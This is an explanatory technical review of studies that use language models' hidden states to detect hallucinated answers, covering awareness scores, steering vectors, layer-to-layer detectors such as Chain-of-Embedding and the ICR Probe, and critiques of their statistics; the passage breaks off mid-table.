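# Hidden-state changes that distinguish correct from hallucinated answers in language models

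## Comparing a model's state before and after an answer

A language model's hidden state, the set of numbers it computes internally as it processes text, usually differs depending on whether the text ends in a correct answer or a hallucinated one, which is fluent but false. In February 2024, Duan, Yang and Tam compared the hidden states of three of Meta's LLaMA-2 models at the end of a question and after an answer. In most of their tests, correct answers changed the direction of the hidden state more than hallucinated answers did.

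### Hidden states, layers and positions

A language model predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer revises every list, partly by using the lists of earlier tokens. The hidden state is the model's list for one token at one layer. The smallest LLaMA-2 model has 32 layers, and each of its hidden states contains 4,096 numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with 4,096 dimensions. A ten-token question produces ten hidden states at each layer, so a claim about "the" hidden state needs to specify the token and the layer.

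A token's hidden state can reflect only that token and the ones before it. The state at the last token of a question can therefore reflect the whole question but none of the answer, while the state at the last token of the answer can reflect both. For this reason, researchers often use the last token's state as a single vector to represent a whole text.

The model computes its next token from the state after the final layer, or last-layer state. As *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) explains, the model first normalises this state to a standard scale. For each token in its vocabulary, it then multiplies the state, number by number, with a stored vector and adds up the products. The sum is that token's score, and a higher score makes the token more likely to come next. Duan, Yang and Tam looked only at the last layer because no earlier state acts directly on the model's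 response. They compared two positions in the text at that layer. People often describe their finding as a change across layers, which the three did not examine.

Much of the later research relies on a probe, a small classifier that learns from examples to predict a label such as "correct" or "hallucinated" from a hidden state. *DECK* (2026), for example, fits logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, to the hidden states at the last token of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's responses to trivia questions. Researchers usually evaluate such detectors by AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a random hallucinated answer as more suspect than a random correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On trivia questions not used for fitting, the probes in *DECK* scored between 0.70 and 0.74 at each of four layers. Duan, Yang and Tam instead computed their measure directly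 from the geometry of the states, without training a probe.

### The awareness score

That geometry rests on cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two arrows *a* and *b*:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of the two vectors' corresponding entries, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

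One of the questions in the study's data asks what happens to a person who eats watermelon seeds. A correct answer is that the seeds pass through the digestive system, and a false one is that watermelons grow in the stomach. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Feed the model the question followed by the correct answer, and separately the question followed by the hallucinated answer.
2. Take the last-layer state at the end of the question, *s*1. It is the same in both runs, since the model has not yet reached the answer.
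3. Take the last-layer state at the end of the hallucinated answer, *s*2, and at the end of the correct answer, *s*3.
4. Compute the awareness score, cos(*s*1, *s*2) − cos(*s*1, *s*3).

Suppose, hypothetically, that the question state has a cosine of 0.60 with the state after the watermelons-in-the-stomach answer and 0.55 with the state after the digestive one. The awareness score is the difference, 0.05. In angles, the hallucinated answer has turned the state by about 53 degrees and the correct answer by nearly 57. A positive score means that the correct answer turned the state more, a negative score means that the hallucinated answer did, and zero means that both turned it equally. The authors call this difference "awareness", but the calculation alone doesn't show that the model is aware of anything.

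Any answer, true or false, should move the model's state a long way, because at the end of the question the model is about to predict the start of an answer, and at the end of the answer it is about to predict whatever comes next, perhaps a line break or another sentence. Subtracting one cosine from the other removes the movement that both answers share, but it leaves in every other difference between them, including their wording. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, took 1,000 pairs of contradictory answers with the same ending, such as "Paris is the capital." and "Madrid is the capital.", and found a mean cosine of 0.87 between the model's internal states for the two answers. The shared last words largely hid the disagreement. Two answers with different last words could presumably produce less similar states even when both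 are true or both are false.

Cosine also ignores length, so it would not change if an answer doubled the length of the state without changing its direction. Some evidence suggests that this loses information, though it concerns other kinds of movement. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) followed hidden states across time and across layers. In models trained to reason at length before answering, the distance a state moved tracked correctness much better than cosine did. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is more similar to the LLaMA-2 models, cosine sometimes did as well or better.

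Anyone repeating the measurement must decide whether to take the last-layer state before or after normalisation, because the two can give different cosines. LLaMA models normalise by dividing the whole state by one number, which preserves angles, and then multiplying each entry by its own learned factor, which can change them. Ruscio and Thompson warn that common software returns the last hidden state already normalised. An earlier version of their work normalised it a second time, and next-token predictions rebuilt from those states matched the model's actual top token in only 16 to 88 percent of cases, depending on the model. After the correction, they matched in 96 to 100 percent of cases.

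The most important feature of the design is that Duan, Yang and Tam supplied both the correct and the hallucinated answers, so the model processed false statements it had not written. The design does not test whether a model's state behaves the same way after its own false answer, but later work tends to test this directly. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026), a study of questions in mixed Hindi and English, reads states at the same two positions, the end of the prompt and the end of the answer, but does so at every layer and on answers the tested models generated. The awareness score could not serve as a detector in that setting, because computing it requires both a correct and a hallucinated answer to the same question, and knowing which is which.

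### The models, the questions and the scores

The study used LLaMA-2 7B and 13B, which have about 7 and 13 billion parameters, and LLaMA-2-Chat 7B, a version of the 7B model that Meta trained further for conversation.

Duan, Yang and Tam's first set of questions is all 817 from *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021). Some people answer these questions falsely because of a common misconception. Each question comes with a set of true and a set of false reference answers. An outside checker who saw one true and one false answer to each of 100 questions disagreed with the labels on 7 percent of them.

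Duan, Yang and Tam took another 1,000 examples from *HaluEval*. To create that dataset, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT a question, its right answer and a passage of relevant facts, and asked for a plausible wrong answer. They did this in two ways and had ChatGPT pick the more convincing result. In one example, the right answer is U.S. Highway 60 and the hallucinated one is U.S. Highway 70. One of the four methods they gave ChatGPT for writing wrong answers was to be too general or too specific, so some of the "hallucinated" answers may be poor rather than false. Because the dataset included the passages, Duan, Yang and Tam could run each model twice, once with the passage before the question and once without it.

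The table gives the mean awareness scores and the *t* statistics that the study reports. The last two columns are calculations from those figures.

| Model | Questions | Awareness score | *t* | Score in standard deviations | Pairs above zero, if scores are normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | TruthfulQA | 0.051 | 10.69 | 0.37 | 65% |
| 13B | TruthfulQA | 0.039 | 12.27 | 0.43 | 67% |
| 7B-Chat | TruthfulQA | 0.035 | 8.47 | 0.30 | 62% |
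| 7B | HaluEval, with reference text | 0.137 | 18.04 | 0.57 | 72% |
| 7B | HaluEval, without | 0.044 | 5.02 | 0.16 | 56% |
| 13B | HaluEval, with reference text | 0.144 | 47.03 | 1.49 | 93% |
| 13B | HaluEval, without | 0.085 | 19.13 | 0.60 | 73% |
| 7B-Chat | HaluEval, with reference text | 0.074 | 16.71 | 0.53 | 70% |
| 7B-Chat | HaluEval, without | −0.162 | −23.94 | −0.76 | 22% |

Eight of the nine means are positive, and chance cannot plausibly explain any of those eight. For 7B on TruthfulQA, the study reports a probability of about 2 in 10²⁵ of a *t* this large if the true mean were zero. Such a small probability shows that an effect exists but not that it is large, because with 817 questions even a modest effect will produce one.

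The size of the effect can be recovered from the same figures. The *t* statistic is the mean score divided by its standard error, and the standard error is the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of the number of questions. Dividing *t* by that square root therefore gives the mean in units of standard deviation, a conversion for paired data that Lakens (2013) sets out in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*. For 7B on TruthfulQA it is 10.69 / √817, or about 0.37. By the customary benchmarks, which Lakens calls arbitrary, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the scores follow a normal curve, as Duan, Yang and Tam checked before running their tests, a mean of 0.37 standard deviations puts roughly 65 percent of question pairs above zero. In the other 35 percent the hallucinated answer turned the state further. That is a real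 tendency, and a weak basis for judging any single answer. (The 65 percent is also not an AUROC, since it compares two answers to the same question, whereas an AUROC compares answers across different questions.)

The effect is much larger when the reference text is present, especially for 13B, where about 93 percent of pairs would fall above zero. A false answer often contradicts that text, though, and the model can detect the mismatch without having learned the fact in training. Li and colleagues saw a similar benefit when they asked ChatGPT directly whether answers were hallucinated: its accuracy on their questions rose from 62.59 to 76.83 percent once they supplied relevant facts. The scores without the reference text are lower for every model, but they come closer to measuring what the model has stored.

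### The negative score

For the Chat model without reference text, the score is −0.162, with a p-value of 1, and Duan, Yang and Tam mark it "ns", for not significant. They used a one-tailed test, which checked only whether each score was greater than zero. UCLA's *What are the differences between one-tailed and two-tailed tests?* describes such a test as "completely disregarding" a relationship in the other direction. A strongly negative score therefore gets the same label as no effect, so "ns" does not show that the model's state failed to distinguish the two kinds of answer.

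The *t* of −23.94 is among the strongest results in the table. The mean is 0.76 standard deviations below zero, further from zero than either HaluEval score for the 7B base model. Assuming a normal distribution, the hallucinated answer turns the Chat model's state more than the correct answer does in about 78 percent of pairs. The state therefore separates the two kinds of answer quite well on these questions, but with a sign opposite to the expected one.

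This weakens the idea that the score measures awareness of falsehood. The same model on the same questions scores 0.074 with the passage and −0.162 without it, so a rule that called the answer with the smaller turn false would mostly be right with the passage and mostly wrong without it. The reversal could come from another difference between the true and false answers, such as their length, or from the Chat model's further training. The scores alone don't show which. When Li and colleagues asked Llama 2-Chat 7B whether a given answer was hallucinated, it was right 49.60 percent of the time. The state can evidently differ a great deal between two sets of answers even when the model judges such answers no better than chance.

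### Comparing models, question types and prompts

Duan, Yang and Tam interpret the TruthfulQA scores to mean that the larger model is less aware of hallucination than the smaller one. They tested the gap of 0.012 between 7B and 13B and found it statistically significant (*t* = 3.01). The ranking reverses on HaluEval, where 13B scores higher than 7B both with the reference text (0.144 against 0.137) and without it (0.085 against 0.044). Even on TruthfulQA, the ranking depends on whether the means are compared as raw cosines or in standard deviations. The 13B scores vary less from question to question, so 13B has the higher mean in standard deviations, and slightly more of its pairs would fall above zero. Cosines from two models with different hidden spaces do not share a natural scale, so there is no clear reason to prefer the raw comparison.

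The awareness scores also rank the models in the reverse order of their truthfulness on TruthfulQA. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on the models, reports that 33.29 percent of 7B's answers were both true and informative, compared with 41.86 percent for 13B and 57.04 percent for 7B-Chat. Three models are too few to establish that the two measures are inversely related, but they do show that a higher awareness score doesn't reliably indicate a more truthful model.

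The study also split TruthfulQA into "adversarial" and "non-adversarial" questions. When Lin and colleagues built the set, they tried their first questions on GPT-3, dropped the ones it consistently answered correctly and kept 437, then wrote 380 more without trying them on the model. The adversarial questions were therefore selected against GPT-3, not LLaMA-2. All three models score higher on the adversarial questions: 0.057 against 0.044 for 7B, 0.044 against 0.032 for 13B, and 0.041 against 0.029 for Chat. But the study only tested whether each subset's score differed from zero, not whether the two scores differed from each other. Gelman (2005), in *The difference*, warned against interpreting a difference between two effects without testing it. In his example only one effect was significant, but the same caution applies when both are significant.

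The reported figures allow a rough version of the missing test, since dividing each score by its *t* gives its standard error. The gap is about 1.4 standard errors for 7B (a gap of 0.013), 1.4 for Chat and 1.9 for 13B, all below the usual significance threshold of about 2. All three gaps are in the same direction, which is suggestive, but the models answered the same questions, so the results are not three independent confirmations.

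Finally, the researchers added encouraging or discouraging prompts. For 7B, the score rose from 0.051 to 0.098 with the encouraging prompt and fell to 0.012 with the discouraging one. For Chat, it rose from 0.035 to 0.087 and fell to −0.014, and the researchers again label the negative score not significant although its *t* is −3.08. These changes might suggest that a sentence of instruction can raise or lower a model's sensitivity to falsehood.

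However, these prompts also make *s*1 differ between the two inputs. Without them, the text is identical in both runs up to the end of the question, so the score compares two changes from the same starting state. The prompts give each answer a different starting state, so the score can shift even if the states after the answers stay the same. Separating the two explanations would require putting the same instruction before the question in both inputs and changing only the answer.

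## The direction of the change, and attempts to use it

The awareness score measures how far an answer turns the last-layer state, but not the direction of the turn. In *Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?*, Duan, Yang and Tam (2024) also looked for one direction that characterises correct answers and another for hallucinated ones. They then tried adding the correct-answer direction to a model's states during generation to see whether its answers improved.

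### Finding the two directions

For each question, the researchers subtracted the state after the correct answer from the state at the end of the question (*s*1 − *s*3), and did the same with the hallucinated answer (*s*1 − *s*2). Each difference is therefore the change from question to answer with its sign reversed. They then ran principal component analysis (PCA) on each set of differences separately, and called the first components the "correct direction" and the "hallucinated direction".

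PCA finds the line along which a set of points is most spread out. Standard PCA subtracts the average point first, so the first component describes how the changes differ between questions and leaves out what they have in common. Im and Li (2025) point out in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* that if every difference vector were identical, their average would equal that vector, but the first component would be undefined because there would be no spread. They also tested adding either the average difference or the principal component to the hidden states of a 7B Llama chat model to encourage one of seven behaviours, such as refusing requests. The average difference gave higher accuracy on all seven, with 90 percent on refusal against 64 percent for the principal component.

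Each of the 2024 directions comes from a single kind of answer, so it can pick up anything that varies a lot among those answers, including topic and format. Neither direction contrasts correct answers with hallucinated ones. Subtracting one change from the other gives that contrast from the same data: (*s*1 − *s*2) − (*s*1 − *s*3) = *s*3 − *s*2. The question state cancels, leaving the difference between the two answer states.

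### Reading the directions as words

To interpret the directions, Duan and colleagues scored every token in the vocabulary against each one, just as the model scores possible next tokens against a last-layer state. These are the ten highest-scoring tokens for LLaMA-2-Chat 7B on HaluEval:

| Direction | Top ten tokens, in order |
|---|---|
| Correct | Correct, Register, YES, Answer, Right, Given, answered, Answer, Original, Introduction |
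| Hallucinated | Sad, Reference, automatisch, Given, Original, nearest, Ev, False, false, Thus |

("Answer" appears twice because the vocabulary has one version with a leading space and one without.)

The researchers consider most of these tokens related to truthfulness, which seems too generous. "Correct", "YES", "Right", "False" and "false" fit, but "Register", "nearest" and "automatisch" do not, and "Given" and "Original" are in both lists. "Answer" may come from the input format. In the study's examples, the label "Answer:" follows the question, so the state at the end of the question probably gives "Answer" a high score, and that state has a plus sign in both differences.

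The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary. As *EasySteer* (2025), a paper on software for steering language models, points out, if *v* is a valid component then so is −*v*. Reversing the direction reverses every token's score, so the ten lowest tokens become the ten highest. *EasySteer* projects the positive and negative examples onto the component and picks the sign that gives the positive ones a higher average. The procedure that Duan and colleagues describe has no such rule. If a researcher picks the sign that puts "Correct" at the top, its position there is weak evidence.

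### The regressions

Duan and colleagues also checked whether the directions agree with the awareness score. Using the Chat model and 1,000 HaluEval questions, they projected each hallucinated difference vector onto the hallucinated direction and each correct one onto the correct direction, then regressed these projections on the awareness score. The slopes were 0.907 for hallucinated answers and 0.867 for correct ones, with R² of 0.362 and 0.323, so the score accounts for about a third of the variation in each. They conclude that when a pair of answers is easier to tell apart, its changes align more closely with the two directions.

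This is weak support, because both variables in the regression are computed from the same vectors. An answer that moves *s*2 further from *s*1 lowers their cosine, and so the awareness score. It usually also lengthens *s*1 − *s*2, which affects the projection. Some correlation could therefore appear even along a direction unrelated to truth. Running the same regressions with random directions, or with directions fitted to other questions, would show how much of the correlation the shared vectors leave unexplained.

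Another problem is that the average hallucinated vector points against the direction named after it. This follows from the intercept for hallucinated answers, which is −0.414. A regression line passes through the average of both variables, and the Chat model's average awareness score on HaluEval was 0.074 with the reference text and −0.162 without it. The average projection of hallucinated answers must therefore be about −0.35 or −0.56, depending on which version the regression used. Reversing the direction would be equally legitimate and would change the slope from 0.907 to −0.907. With either sign, the regression shows that hallucinated answers tend to move the state less along this line when the awareness score is high, which is close to what a high score means by definition.

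### Blocking attention to the question

One experiment in the study varies the layer, although it still measures only last-layer states. It blocks part of attention, the mechanism through which a token draws on the states of earlier tokens. From layer 20 upward, Duan and colleagues stopped the last input token from attending to the question. They then measured the straight-line (L2) distance between that token's last-layer states with and without the block.

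On HaluEval, the block moved the state further after correct answers than after hallucinated ones in all three models. The researchers infer that a model needs to take more information directly from the question to answer correctly than to hallucinate. But the answers were supplied to the models, so the result concerns how the final state depends on the question once the answer is already there. Even with the block, the last token can still use what it took from the question below layer 20, and it can attend to earlier answer tokens that have attended to the question.

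The researchers then varied the block's starting layer, using every fifth layer from 0 to 30, and plotted the effect for correct answers minus the effect for hallucinated ones. This gap falls as the starting layer moves from 0 to 10, rises from 10 to 20, and falls again after 20. They interpret the rise as a sign that the information in layers 10 to 20 is the most useful for telling hallucinated answers from correct ones, and note that earlier work on detectors also favoured middle layers.

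The design cannot really locate information in this way, because every block extends from its starting layer to the top of the model. Starting at layer 10 instead of layer 20 only adds layers 10 to 19 to the block. Suppose the gap is 8 when the block starts at layer 20 and 5 when it starts at layer 10. Blocking the ten middle layers as well has then reduced the gap by 3. The effects of different layers probably don't simply add up, since a block in one layer changes what later layers receive. But if they did, the curve would suggest that the early and late layers widen the gap and the middle layers narrow it, which is nearly the reverse of the published interpretation. Blocking only layers 10 to 19, and then other ranges of the same width, would test the claim more directly.

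### Adding the correct direction

In their last experiment, Duan and colleagues used steering, which means adding a vector to a model's hidden states to change its output. They multiplied the correct direction by 100 and added it to the last-layer state at every step of generation.

The effect is simple to work out if they added it after the final normalisation. As Hu, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *HARP*, write it, the token scores are *Wh*, where *h* is the last-layer state and *W* is the matrix of stored token vectors. Adding 100*d* to the state gives

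*W*(*h* + 100*d*) = *Wh* + 100*Wd*

The second term doesn't contain *h*, so each token gets a bonus or penalty that is the same for every question and at every step. If the sign is the same, the largest bonuses go to the tokens in the table above, led by "Correct" and "Register". The last-layer state is used only to choose the next token, so the vector can influence later steps only through the tokens already generated. If the researchers added the vector before normalisation, the size of its effect would vary with the state, but it would still favour the same tokens.

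One of the study's examples asks for how many NFL expansion teams a coach fired by the Houston Texans had been the first head coach. The supplied passage contains the answer, two. The model responds "1 Ernest Dominic Capers" without steering and "2" with it. Suppose the original scores were 12.0 for "1" and 11.5 for "2", and the added vector raises the score of "2" by 0.8 relative to "1". The steered model would then correctly answer "2" here, but it would also answer "2" to a question with the same original scores whose correct answer is 1.

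The "1" in the model's answer before steering, "1 Ernest Dominic Capers", may not mean "one". The model's unsteered response to a different question begins "1 Caltech" and continues with "2 MIT" and "3 Harvard University", which looks like a numbered list without punctuation. "1 Ernest Dominic Capers" could also be the first item of a list. If so, steering changed the format of the response as much as its content.

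The researchers print ten such examples, which they selected because steering had improved the response. In at least two of them, the original answer was already correct and steering only shortened it. For example, a correct sentence about two Chinese cities became "China". The researchers do not report accuracy for the whole dataset or how many correct answers steering made wrong, so the examples cannot show whether steering helps overall.

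### Later measurements of steering

Researchers have since measured this on whole test sets. They usually steer at earlier layers, where the rest of the network can respond differently to the same vector on different questions. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, fitted a correctness direction to 200 TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the other 617. They added the direction at one layer, at strengths from −5 to +5, and compared its effect with those of a random direction and a direction perpendicular to the correctness direction. The table gives the fall in the error rate, in percentage points, between −5 and +5. A negative number means errors rose.

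| Model | Error rate, unsteered | Correctness direction | Random | Perpendicular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 56% | 9.1 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 72% | 9.1 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 65% | 10.0 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 59% | 5.3 | −1.9 | −1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63% | 4.4 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 57% | 2.8 | −3.1 | −4.5 |

The correctness direction beats both controls in every model, so it does affect the answers. The practical gain is smaller than it looks in the table, because about half of the range comes from deliberately making the model worse. For Qwen2-7B, steering toward correctness lowered the error rate from 56 to 52 percent. In Gemma, the controls moved the error rate more than the correctness direction did. Cho and colleagues also scored each answer by whether it shared more words with the correct or the incorrect reference answers. In a separate test,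 they found that this method agreed poorly with a language model acting as judge.

They also found that the correctness directions for TruthfulQA and HaluEval are nearly perpendicular (absolute cosine 0.08). A direction taken from HaluEval alone, like the ones in the 2024 tables, may therefore have little effect on other kinds of questions.

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, steered seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters on 500 trivia questions. Their steering vector was the difference between the average hidden states for right and wrong answers. Steering corrected none of the wrong answers in any model at any of the six strengths they tried. They added the vector only once, at one layer, just before the answer began. They acknowledge that a broader intervention might work.

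Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, tested four models on four sets of medical questions. Their probes detected hallucinated answers with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.86. They then tried steering the models with a first principal component, with a difference of averages, and with the individual neurons most associated with hallucination. Steering did not significantly outperform the controls in any of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, and stronger steering didn't raise the share of correct answers. Some combinations had fewer than 50 hallucinated answers to test on, too few to rule out a modest effect.

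The same gap between predicting correctness and improving answers appears in a much smaller system. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-million-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles. By the end of the model's reasoning, a probe could predict whether its final answer would be right with an AUROC of about 0.94. No direction they tried consistently improved the answers, including vectors they had optimised to make correct answers more likely.

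The best results come from more selective methods. Inference-Time Intervention, from 2023, adds vectors only to certain attention heads. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) reports that this method raised the share of LLaMA-7B's TruthfulQA answers that were both true and informative from 30.5 to 42.3 percent. It also made the model worse at predicting ordinary web text, raising its average loss from 2.16 to 2.41. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) describes a method that adjusts the intervention to the model's current state. This method raised Llama-3-8B's combined score for truth and informativeness on TruthfulQA by about 17 percent, while more than 96 percent of the answers remained informative.

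The disagreement may come partly from the questions used. *HACK* (2025) separates hallucinations in which the model lacks the knowledge from those in which it has the knowledge but still answers wrongly. Steering improved accuracy substantially on the second kind and much less on the first. This makes sense because a vector that is the same for every question cannot supply a missing fact. The result also suggests that steering helps more on TruthfulQA, where a model may know the truth but repeat a misconception, than on trivia questions about facts it never learned.

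## Measuring change from layer to layer and training a detector

Duan, Yang and Tam compared hidden states at two positions in the last layer. Many later detectors instead compare the hidden states of the same tokens at different layers. Because the text is the same, the difference reflects the processing in the layers between them. Unlike the awareness score, these detectors can also judge a single generated answer.

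Each layer of a transformer adds an update to the state it receives, so a token in a 32-layer model has 33 states, counting the one that enters the first layer, and 32 updates between them. Using these to predict whether an answer is hallucinated requires several decisions, each of which can change the result.

An answer usually has many tokens, so a method must either pick one, often the last, or average over them all. Measuring how far each token's state moves and then averaging those distances can give a different result from averaging the states first and measuring how far the average moves. If one token's state moves by (1, 0) between two layers and another's moves by (−1, 0), the average distance is 1, but the average state doesn't move.

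Researchers must also choose which layers to compare (every adjacent pair, or a few further apart) and whether to measure the distance, the angle or the whole difference vector between them. Finally, they can use a fixed formula or train a classifier. A fixed formula needs no labelled answers once someone has decided whether a high value means correct or hallucinated. A classifier learns this from labelled examples, but it also learns any incidental differences between the two groups in its training data.

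### Chain-of-Embedding, a fixed formula

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-Free LLM Self-Evaluation*, average the hidden states of all the answer's tokens at each layer. For a model with *L* layers this gives a chain of vectors, *h*0 to *hL*. They then measure how far the chain moves at each step, and how much it turns:

Mag = (1/*L*) × sum over steps of ‖*h*(*l*+1) − *h*(*l*)‖ / ‖*hL* − *h*0‖

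Ang = (1/*L*) × sum over steps of angle(*h*(*l*), *h*(*l*+1)) / angle(*h*0, *hL*)

The denominators are the direct distance and angle between the first and last vectors. Dividing by them keeps an answer from scoring high merely because its endpoints are far apart. The simpler of the paper's two scores, CoE-R, is Mag − Ang, and a higher score should mean the answer is more likely to be correct.

Take a model with two layers whose two-dimensional states follow the path (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 2). The steps have lengths 1 and 1.414, and the direct distance is 2.236, so Mag is ½ × 2.414 / 2.236 = 0.540. Each step turns the vector by 45 degrees out of a total of 90, so Ang is ½ × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. The score is 0.040. Changing only the middle point gives quite different scores:

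| Path | Mag | Ang | CoE-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 2) | 0.540 | 0.5 | 0.040 |
| (1, 0), (0.5, 1), (0, 2) | 0.500 | 0.5 | 0 |
| (1, 0), (0.2, −0.2), (0, 2) | 0.678 | 1.0 | −0.322 |

The second path is a straight line. The third passes close to the origin, where a short move can turn a vector through a large angle, so its angle grows more than its distance.

Wang and colleagues first looked at answers from Alibaba's Qwen2-7B in mathematics, reasoning, general knowledge and reading comprehension. In all four areas, correct answers had a larger magnitude and a smaller angle than incorrect ones. When the researchers projected the chains onto two dimensions, the chains for incorrect answers were closer to the origin. They liken the longer route of correct answers to slow, deliberate human thinking, though the measurements only show a difference in geometry. They also needed labelled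 answers to find out whether each feature was higher or lower for correct answers. After that, the formula uses no labels, but it assumes that the same pattern holds in other models.

The second score, CoE-C, represents each step as a vector in a plane, with the distance the chain moved as its length and the angle by which the chain turned as its direction. CoE-C is the length of the average vector. The published formula uses the raw distances and angles, without the denominators. Adding the same angle to every step would rotate all the vectors together and leave the score unchanged, so CoE-C depends on the distances and on how uneven the turns are, but not on how large the turns are overall. This fits the paper's ablation, a test that removes one part of a method at a time. For Llama3-8B and Qwen2-7B, magnitude alone came within 0.016 of CoE-C's AUROC in all four domains.

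The main test covered seven models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, and compared CoE with ten other methods that need no labels.

| Domain | CoE-C, mean of seven models | Best other method, mean | CoE-C, Llama2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Reasoning | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Knowledge | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.55 |

CoE-C beats the alternatives on average, but it's a weak detector outside mathematics. It does even worse on Llama2-7B, the model most like the ones Duan and colleagues studied.

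CoE-R fails badly on Qwen1.5-7B's mathematics answers, where its AUROC is 0.38, worse than guessing. On the same answers, CoE-C scores 0.77 and magnitude alone scores 0.75, which suggests that the angle term caused the failure.

The case for a fixed formula over a trained probe is strongest when the test questions differ from the training questions. Wang and colleagues compared CoE-C, a fixed formula, with the probe from Inference-Time Intervention, trained on TruthfulQA, using Llama3-8B. The probe scored 0.83 on TruthfulQA but only 0.46 to 0.48 on two mathematics datasets and a set of questions about theorems. CoE-C scored 0.75 on TruthfulQA and 0.60 to 0.75 on the other three.

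Results on newer models weaken this case. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* retested CoE on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. CoE-C scored 0.40, 0.44 and 0.29 on three Qwen3 models and 0.43 on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. All four were trained to reason at length before answering. SmolLM3-3B was too, but CoE-C scored 0.71 on it, so the reversal doesn't affect every reasoning model. Without labelled answers, a user couldn't tell whether it affected theirs.

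The same study measured the average distance between a token's states at adjacent layers and between adjacent tokens' states at the same layer. In all five reasoning models, the distance between tokens predicted correctness better, with AUROCs of 0.55 to 0.72, compared with 0.41 to 0.59 for the distance between layers.

Its results also show how much the order of averaging could matter. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, CoE-C scored 0.64 and the plain distance between layers scored 0.35. Both measures rise as the steps between layers get longer, but CoE-C averages the tokens before measuring, while the plain distance averages them afterwards.

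### HalluShift and CrossHallu

HalluShift (Dasgupta and colleagues, 2025) trains a classifier on many measurements between layers, so nobody has to decide in advance whether a higher value of each measurement indicates a hallucination or a correct answer. *CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) extends it to six models answering questions in English and Arabic. It takes every second layer and applies softmax to each hidden state, which converts its entries into positive numbers that add up to 1. It then compares each selected layer with the next using cosine similarity and Wasserstein distance. Wasserstein distance treats the two lists of numbers as piles of earth and measures the least work needed to reshape one into the other.

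The classifier is a small neural network that receives these values averaged over the answer's tokens, along with similar measurements of attention and statistics on the probabilities the model gave to its tokens. The tested models wrote the answers, and GPT-4o labelled them, agreeing with a human annotator on 91 percent of a sample of 180. On the English version of TruthfulQA, AUROCs across the six models ranged from 0.67 to 0.83 with all the features and from 0.65 to 0.80 with the hidden-state measurements alone.

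Alansari and colleagues conclude that cosine similarity is more helpful than Wasserstein distance. In their plots, the cosine curves for hallucinated and correct answers separate more consistently, especially in the upper layers. The Wasserstein curves mostly overlap, and their shape depends more on the model than on whether the answer is correct. This evidence is weak because the plots show representative examples and give no separate AUROC for each measure. The cosine is also taken after softmax, so it doesn't measure the angle between the original states, and the finding doesn't apply directly to CoE.

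In the plots, cosine similarity between layers typically stays between 0.85 and 1 through the early and middle layers, then drops sharply over the last few. This happens for both correct and hallucinated answers, so a large change in the last layers is not in itself a sign of hallucination.

In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) tested a much simpler measure under HalluShift's name, one minus the cosine similarity between the states at 60 and 85 percent of the model's depth. On Llama-3.3-70B, it scored 0.43 on TruthfulQA and 0.31 on HaluBench, a set of questions from several domains. They describe the method as near chance, but 0.31 is well below chance, and reversing the sign would make it 0.69. We can infer little about the full HalluShift from this result, because its classifier could have learned the right sign from its training data.

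### The ICR Probe

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *ICR Probe*, look at what produces each layer's update. The update has two parts:

new state = old state + attention part + feed-forward part

Attention draws on the context, while the feed-forward network processes one token at a time and is often described by researchers as a store of facts learned in training. If hallucinated answers relied on the context and stored facts in different proportions than correct answers do, measuring those proportions might make it possible to detect them.

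The obvious approach would be to divide the attention part by the whole update. Zhang and colleagues rejected this because the feed-forward network receives the attention part as an input and may simply reinforce it. They estimate the balance indirectly, for every answer token at every layer:

1. Subtract the old state from the new one to get the update.
2. Measure how far the update points along the hidden state of each token in the context, and convert these values into a distribution with softmax.
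3. Average the layer's attention scores over its attention heads, which shows how much the current token attends to each of the others.
4. Compare the two distributions over the 20 tokens with the highest attention, using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when they are identical and approaches 1 as they diverge.

The result is called the ICR score. A low score means that the update points toward the tokens the model was attending to. Zhang and colleagues take a low score as a sign that attention drove the update, and a high score as a sign that the feed-forward network did. They average the scores over the answer's tokens to get one number per layer, then train a small neural network with fewer than 16,000 parameters to predict hallucination from these numbers.

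They compared it with SAPLMA, a method that Azaria and Mitchell published in 2023. SAPLMA is a probe on the hidden state at one layer, so it doesn't measure change at all. These are the AUROCs on Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| Dataset | SAPLMA | ICR Probe |
|---|---|---|
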